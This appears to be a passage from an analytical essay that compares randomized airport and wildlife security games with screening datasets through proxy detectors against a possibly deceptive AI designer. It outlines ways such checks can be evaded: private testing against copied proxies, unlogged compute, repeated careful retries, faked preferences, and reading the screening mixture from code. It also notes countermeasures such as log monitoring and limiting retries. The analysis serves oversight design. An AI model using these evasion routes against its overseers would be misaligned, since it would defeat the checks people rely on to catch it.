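A patrol also protects any target it visits, at least partly. If three dog teams choose at random among eight equally valuable terminals, they cover each one 37.5% of the time, and six teams cover each one 75% of the time. Adding proxies doesn't help in this way if a dataset gets past all of them, just as no patrol schedule would help against a bomb that no dog can smell. The security games show how to distribute detectors that work, but not that randomizing helps when the detectors share a weakness. The forecaster therefore can't assume that a larger pool of proxies or a better mixture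 will bring gains like ARMOR's.

Another difference is that a terrorist can watch an airport but can't practice on a copy of it, and every visit risks attracting attention. A designer with copies of the proxies can test datasets privately until one passes. Taylor and colleagues count longer planning as a benefit of good security, because it may discourage attackers and gives the authorities more time to discover the plot. The forecaster can recover some of this benefit if the designer has to use the company's computers, because many small training runs on similar data should be visible in the logs. The forecaster gets no such warning if the designer has its own computers.

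The airport games also end after a single attack, which attackers have strong reasons to plan carefully. In what An and Tambe call *green security games*, poachers or illegal fishermen return repeatedly, and the defender revises its patrols in light of past attacks. Someone who submits many datasets is more like a poacher in this respect. But An and Tambe expect poachers to plan each attempt less carefully than terrorists do, because less depends on it. An AI designer could make many attempts and plan each one carefully. Unlike an airport, the forecaster therefore needs to limit retries. It also can't safely learn the designer's preferences from past submissions if the designer may be faking those preferences.

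At one-off public events such as marathons, attackers may have no chance to observe how patrols are distributed. An and Tambe point out that a schedule drawn from the best mixture then doesn't necessarily outperform the best fixed schedule. A company that trains one large model a year also gives the designer few chances to observe its choices, but the designer may know the mixture from the code even if the company has never used it. The argument for a fixed choice applies only if the designer has had no way to learn or calculate the forecaster's plan.
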